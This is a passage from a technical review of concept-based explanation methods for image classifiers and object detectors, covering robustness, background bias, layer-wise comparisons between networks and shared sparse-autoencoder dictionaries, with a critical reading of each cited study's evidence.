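To quantify confusion, they divided the smallest distance between a concept's vectors and those of any other concept by the average distance within the concept. A low score means poor separation. "Truck" scored between 0.04 and 0.12 depending on the network, and "zebra" between 0.36 and 0.78. But the smallest distance depends on a single pair of vectors, so one vehicle with two labels can bring the score close to zero. Large categories are also more likely to contain such a pair, and "car" had more examples than any category except "person". Ranking categories by this score is a reasonable way to decide which ones to check, but the score doesn't measure how often the network confuses them.

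To find outliers, the researchers add up each vector's distances to all the others for the same concept and inspect the images with the highest totals. These included an animal whose label traced only its contour and left the inside empty, a "person" of whom only a hand was visible, and blurred or distorted pictures of cats. Some are labelling errors. Others, such as the hand, resemble the partly hidden pedestrians that worry safety engineers. The researchers assume that networks are prone to fail on such images but leave the comparison with the networks' actual errors to future work, so for now a distant vector is only a reason to look at an image.

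### Noise tests

Fitting each vector to one image from a fixed starting point should remove the random variation between training runs that affected TCAV, but the vector can still change if the image does. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to 950 images, kept the outlines the same, and compared the old and new vectors using cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean.

With Gaussian noise at 1 percent of the brightness range, similarity was at least 0.95 in every tested layer except SWIN's, where it fell as low as 0.79. At 10 percent, similarity ranged from 0.85 in one ViT layer to 0.47 in SWIN's last layer. The second test turned random pixels black or white. Changing 1 percent of the pixels reduced similarity to 0.53 in YOLOv5's last tested layer and to 0.40 in one layer of DETR.

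The researchers call the vectors consistently robust even to large amounts of noise, and describe the similarities as generally above or around 0.6. In the harshest black-and-white test, 7 of the 17 layers were below 0.6. Even 0.6 is not reassuring, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found about the same similarity for vectors trained without the concept. The results support the use of LoCEs on clean images, but an engineer analysing night scenes or rain would have to repeat the test under those conditions. It is also unclear from the similarity scores whether the fit has become less reliable or the noise has changed what the network encodes.

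### The background in the vector

A LoCE separates a concept from its surroundings in a single image, so the same cat can receive different vectors in different surroundings. If the cat sits on a smooth sofa, channels that respond to fur may be enough to mark it. If a dog sits beside it, fur no longer distinguishes the cat from the dog, and the fit has to rely on other channels.

Mikriukov and colleagues argue that this is an advantage. Someone debugging a network often wants to know how it distinguishes this particular cat from this particular sofa, and global methods average that information away. Because the vectors also reflect an object's surroundings, they are useful for searching a photo collection. A search starting from a cat next to a monitor returned mostly other cats near monitors or laptops. A search starting from baseball players also returned skiers, which suggests that the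 network groups people by sporting activity more than by setting.

The defence works for image search but is weaker for safety analysis. If the vectors for "pedestrian" form two clusters, the network may encode pedestrians in two ways, or the pedestrians may have stood in front of two kinds of background. Some clusters for "person" contained tennis players, skiers or surfers, and between these groups body, equipment and scenery all change together. The researchers propose pasting each object onto many random backgrounds and fitting one vector to all the copies.

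Schwalbe and Mikriukov took up the question of backgrounds with a larger group. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto ten kinds of scene, including roads, fields, forests and rooms full of machinery. They tested Net2Vec vectors and averaged LoCEs in seven networks, on 20 concepts from one dataset and 50 from another. For each concept, they compared the IoU on one kind of scene with the IoU on randomly chosen scenes. These are the percentage changes on roads for the concepts most relevant to driving, averaged over the seven networks:

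| Concept | Net2Vec | Averaged LoCEs |
|---|---|---|
| Car | −6.8 | −2.5 |
| Bus | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Person | −2.3 | +1.9 |
| Horse | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Cow | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Sheep | +1.2 | −2.2 |

Schwalbe and colleagues motivate the study with the danger of overlooking an animal on the road, but horses and cows were about as easy to mark there as elsewhere, and so were wild boar with Net2Vec (+0.7 percent). These results don't support the researchers' description of road scenes as a consistent and alarming cause of worse results. The drop for cars on roads is more worrying, because a car detector has to work there. Machinery scenes had the largest effects, lowering Net2Vec's IoU by 27.5 percent for cars and 17.9 percent for cows, which the researchers attribute to the scenes' rich texture. Averaging over seven networks may also hide a strong road bias in one of them, so a manufacturer would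 need the figures for its own detector.

The background matters more when the comparison is with the original photographs. For "sheep", IoU on the original backgrounds was 17.5 percent higher than on random ones with Net2Vec, and 38.6 percent higher with averaged LoCEs. For "cat", the differences were 10.6 and 31.5 percent. Unnatural edges around the pasted objects may explain part of this, but the edges were the same for both methods. The differences are larger for LoCEs, as one would expect from vectors fitted to one background at a time.

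Training on randomized backgrounds changed the vectors considerably and made them more robust, and one new background per image was enough to give useful results. Retraining the vectors also helps locate the cause of a bias. If a vector marks cars poorly on roads but improves after training on random backgrounds, the fault lay in the images used to compute it. If the weakness remains, Schwalbe and colleagues take it as a sign that the network itself encodes cars less well on roads.

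## Comparing what different object detectors have learned

Two networks with the same accuracy may have learned different things. This matters to a manufacturer that is considering replacing a detector that encodes cars poorly on roads with an equally accurate one. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, demonstrated the difference with two copies of the classifier ResNet-18. They trained both on bird photographs, after pasting a small pink square onto some of them. For one copy, the square appeared only on photographs of the common eider, a sea duck, so it helped to identify that species. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help. Both copies classified about 34 percent of the test images correctly, but when the researchers used the second copy's activations to predict how strongly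 the first would respond to the square, the correlation was about zero.

In the comparison paper, Mikriukov and colleagues look for shared concepts and differences between object detectors. They can't compare concept vectors directly, because two layers usually have different numbers of channels, and the tenth channel of one network doesn't correspond to the tenth channel of another. Instead, they compare the results the vectors give on the same test images.

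### Two measures of similarity

The unsupervised measure starts with the patterns that ICE finds in one layer of each network. For every pattern and test image, the program rescales the heatmap to values between 0 and 1, enlarges it to a common size and keeps the pixels above a threshold. This gives a mask of the places where the pattern occurs. The similarity of pattern i in one layer and pattern j in the other is the average IoU of their masks over N test images:

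unsupervised similarity(i, j) = (1/N) · sum over images of IoU(mask of i, mask of j)

For example, if one mask has 40 pixels, the other has 50 and they share 30, together they cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. With five patterns per layer, the comparison produces a table of 25 values. If the two layers encode the same five concepts, each row and each column should contain one high value.

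For the supervised measure, the engineer chooses the concepts. TCAV computes a vector for "head" in each layer, and the program takes the cosine similarity between that vector and the activations of every test image. Each layer then has a series of numbers, one per image. The measure is the Pearson correlation r between the two series, averaged over M concepts:

supervised similarity(u, v) = (1/M) · sum over concepts of r(cosines in layer u, cosines in layer v)

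Four invented images show how this works:

| Test image | Cosine with "head" in layer u | Cosine with "head" in layer v |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Person across the street | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Distant crowd | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Empty road | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The means are 0.5 and 0.3. The products of each image's two deviations from these means add up to 0.12. The squared deviations add up to 0.20 and 0.10, so r = 0.12 / √(0.20 × 0.10) = 0.85. By this measure the layers largely agree even though the values in layer v are lower, because correlation ignores differences in level and scale. Mikriukov and colleagues describe this as comparing rankings, but Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves. Spearman's, which they mention as an alternative, uses only the order and would give 0.80 here.

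The unsupervised measure depends on where a pattern's strength passes the threshold, but not by how much. Because the researchers used 1D vectors, the supervised measure depends on the pattern's strength regardless of location.

### Matches between three detectors

Mikriukov and colleagues compared the three detectors from the stability study, all trained on MS COCO. Each has a different backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into activation maps. YOLOv5s uses DarkNet, SSD uses VGG and Faster R-CNN uses MobileNetV3.

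For the unsupervised test, the researchers used MS COCO photographs of people and CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used ICE to extract five patterns per layer from 100 CelebA images and ten per layer from 300 COCO images. They set the mask threshold at 0.25 and compared the masks on another 100 images from each collection.

On CelebA, the researchers found one layer in each detector whose five patterns matched one to one: "hair", "upper face", "lower face", "neck" and "background". Between YOLOv5 and SSD, the matches for "upper face" and "lower face" changed least when the researchers varied the threshold. In poorly chosen layers, a pattern had several possible matches or none. On COCO, some of the ten patterns had no recognizable meaning and no counterpart in the other detectors. After inspecting the most similar pairs, the researchers identified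 "legs", "head" and "background" in all three detectors.

Schwalbe and co-authors conclude that CNNs learn similar concepts regardless of architecture. The matches are evidence that the three detectors learned similar concepts, but all three were trained on the same images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data. The researchers also chose the best layers by inspecting masks and similarity tables, and did not repeat the comparison on fresh images with those layers fixed. Searching many layers for the best match raises the chance of finding a good one by luck.

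A mask also shows only where a pattern lies, not what it represents. The faces in CelebA are framed alike, so a pattern that just marked the top of the picture would overlap with "hair" in most photographs. The paper gives no chance level for the scores, and large masks overlap substantially by chance. Two random masks that each cover half of an image have an IoU of about one third. A simple control would compare one detector's mask for a photograph with the other detector's mask for a different photograph. If the IoU stayed high, the match would be due more to framing than to content.

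This makes the three COCO matches more convincing than the five on CelebA, since people in COCO appear in many positions. Mikriukov and colleagues nevertheless recommend uniform collections such as CelebA, because ICE finds clearer patterns in them. Their advice is sensible for finding concepts but risky for deciding whether two networks share them. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the threshold and on the masks' low and differing resolutions, and that a person still has to check the concept vectors by eye.

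Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) do correct for chance in a much larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They analysed 162 models, 99 of them convolutional. They recorded which of 22,248 object photographs each model represents as similar, broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model, and scored each dimension by how well it matched a dimension in every other model. They shuffled the photographs to obtain the chance level. After this correction, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model reached a median of 0.84.

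Among 64 models trained on the same classification task, architecture had no statistically significant effect on the scores. This supports a weaker version of the 2023 claim, in which models of different types share some of what they learn and no type is clearly different from the rest. But Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete". Training data made little difference among models trained on large, varied collections. In a separate comparison of four models that differed only in training data, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, about half the score of those trained on varied objects.

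Their study also shows that comparing networks by concepts a person can name favours the concepts they have in common. Human raters found no recognizable content in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4 percent of the most shared ones. The least shared dimensions contributed just as much as the most shared ones to a model's overall pattern of similarities, so two detectors could agree on "head", "legs" and "torso" and still differ in much of what they encode.

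### Does similarity follow depth?

The comparison paper's second main claim is that similar concepts appear at similar relative depths. A layer a third of the way through one network should most resemble a layer a third of the way through another, even if one network has many more layers. Mikriukov and colleagues base this on the supervised measure, using 200 MS COCO images. When they compared all 21 convolutional layers of SSD with all 55 of YOLOv5, similarity was highest between layers at similar relative depths. They suggest that engineers can save computing time by comparing about ten evenly spaced layers.

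The concepts were the three body parts from the stability study and four parts of the face, which ICE had also found in YOLOv5. The test therefore measures how far other detectors encode concepts prominent in YOLOv5, and it could not reveal a concept that only SSD had learned. Face parts gave higher similarities than body parts, and over a wider range of layers. The researchers infer that the detectors represent these simpler concepts better.

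Faster R-CNN fits the pattern less neatly. Its MobileNetV3 backbone showed two separate regions of similarity to the other detectors, in layers 0 to 3 and layers 5 to 8 of the eleven selected. The researchers attribute this to MobileNetV3's inverted residual blocks, which have shortcuts that carry information past some of the filters. They may be right, but Faster R-CNN also detects objects differently from the other two, first proposing regions and then classifying them. Testing Faster R-CNN with another backbone would show which difference matters. Since two of the three pairs include Faster R-CNN, only one pair, YOLOv5 and SSD, shows the clean diagonal.

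The best-matching CelebA layers also fit poorly with the claim that concepts appear at the same relative depth. In the paper's list of selected layers, numbered from 0 to 10 by depth, the YOLOv5 layer is number 3, the SSD layer falls between 5 and 6, and the Faster R-CNN layer is number 9. If the claim held, these positions should be close together.

Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers counted layers. They describe the listed layers as spread over the backbone, but in YOLOv5's standard design the last five belong to the later part of the detector, which combines activation maps before predicting boxes. Within the backbone alone, the matching YOLOv5 layer is close to the end, much nearer to the position in Faster R-CNN. SSD's list may have a similar problem, since six of its eleven entries come from layers labelled "extra". But the clean diagonal also used all of YOLOv5's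 convolutional layers, so redefining depth would change that result too. Relative depth is a reasonable guide to where to start looking, but it isn't reliable enough to justify skipping the layers in between, especially for a detector with an unusual backbone.

### Counting clusters in SSD and YOLOv5

GCPV offers another way to compare detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the per-image vectors for several kinds of vehicles and animals, combining three layers of each detector. They split the tree under two purity rules: the relaxed rule required 80 percent of a branch to belong to one category and the strict rule 90 percent. Ideally, each category would form one cluster. These are the averages over 50 runs:

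| Rule | Clusters in SSD | Clusters in YOLOv5 | Purity in SSD | Purity in YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 16.3 | 10.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Strict | 30.2 | 16.9 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The researchers conclude that SSD's feature space is more fragmented and suggest that this may help explain why SSD performs worse. The gap in cluster counts is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.0 clusters for SSD and 1.7 for YOLOv5 under the relaxed rule. The gap also remains with only one layer for YOLOv5, which then has 10.0 clusters under the relaxed rule and 20.4 under the strict one.

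The explanation is less certain than the count. The researchers tested only one set of SSD layers and did not match the detectors' layer sets by depth, so other SSD layers might separate the categories better. Poorly fitted vectors would also scatter and create extra clusters, and the 2023 fits used starting weights that later proved a bad choice in YOLOv5. If more fits failed in SSD, its feature space would look fragmented for that reason alone. Two detectors are also too few to establish a link between fragmentation and performance.

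### One vector for all layers

Comparing networks is harder when a concept's vectors are inconsistent across the layers of a single network, as Nicolson and colleagues found with coloured shapes. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove this inconsistency by merging a concept's vectors from all layers into one. They first compress each layer's vector to a common length, then train a small network to bring the compressed vectors for the same concept together and push them away from vectors computed on random images. A final module fuses the results, and decoders convert the fused vector back into a vector for each layer, where TCAV can compute a score as usual.

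The scores vary much less across layers. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in the classifier GoogLeNet, their standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But training the final module directly penalizes variation between these scores, so the drop mainly shows that the training worked. A merged vector could still give similar but wrong scores across layers. A second penalty keeps it close to the original vectors, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

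An attack gives more independent evidence. He and colleagues altered the example images for "dotted" to distort the analysis in one layer. In that layer, the ordinary TCAV score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the merged vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. The merged vector's advantage was smaller when averaged over the layers: the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the merged vector's from 0.37 to 0.53. These results cover only one concept in one network.

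Merging is useful for an engineer who needs one score per concept, but it hides the differences between layers that the comparison paper was meant to measure. Networks also still differ from one another after merging. With merged vectors, the average score of "honeycombed" for the class "honeycomb" was 0.90 in GoogLeNet, 0.59 in ResNet50V2 and 0.51 in MobileNetV2. He and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that architectures emphasize different features.

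### Newer comparisons between networks

Kondapaneni and colleagues address two weaknesses of the mask comparison, which doesn't show what a pattern represents or whether the network uses it. They extract ten concepts for each class from one network, then fit a linear model that predicts, from the other network's activations, how strongly each concept appears in each image patch. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths is the similarity score. They also replace the actual strengths with the predicted ones and check whether the first network's output changes. Poor predictions changed the output for important concepts but not for unimportant ones.

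Most concepts were fairly similar across networks, with correlations above 0.6, but a few important ones were not. ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small transformer, are about equally accurate. ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, while ViT-S's predictions relied too much on weight plates and too little on people. ViT-S may therefore lack the concept, although the test covered only one of its layers and would miss a concept that a linear model can't read out. This result is more useful to a safety engineer than an overall similarity score because it identifies a specific difference to investigate.

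Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to learn the concepts of several networks together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry serves as a concept. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one system on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, the system encodes one model's activations and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of all three. More than 1,000 of its 6,144 concepts were active about equally often in every model, though not necessarily on the same image regions. Among the 1,000 most important concepts, only about the first 100 occurred in all three models together at least half the time. Some concepts appeared only in DINOv2, including converging perspective lines and tilted views.

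Learning concepts jointly can also create some of the agreement found between models. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained separately on each model, only 23 to 38 percent of the concepts had a close match, compared with none for random vectors. They interpret the rest as concepts that separate training may miss. Alternatively, joint training may favour combinations that suit all three models but are not natural units of any one of them.

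Nasiri-Sarvi and Rivaz (2025), in *SPARC*, impose agreement more strictly by making every model use the same dictionary entries for a given input. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, learn one dictionary for all models and a private one for each model's unshared concepts. Their shared dictionary accounts for about 54 percent of the variance in the models' activations, which they compare with 20 percent for universal sparse autoencoders and 41 percent for SPARC. But those two lower figures are for reconstructing one model's activations from another's, while the shared dictionary reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own code. This is an easier task, so the figures don't establish that the shared dictionary captures more common knowledge. Zhu and Luo also acknowledge that the division between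 shared and private concepts depends on a setting that users must tune by trial and error. They included a CNN, ConvNeXt, in some tests, but neither they nor Thasarathan and colleagues tested an object detector.

Similar representations of a concept may also hide differences on individual images. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the directions in which models place one concept relative to another, and reports similarities between models that are 0.18 to 0.28 higher for concepts than for single images. Two detectors could therefore have similar average representations of "pedestrian" and still differ on a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car.
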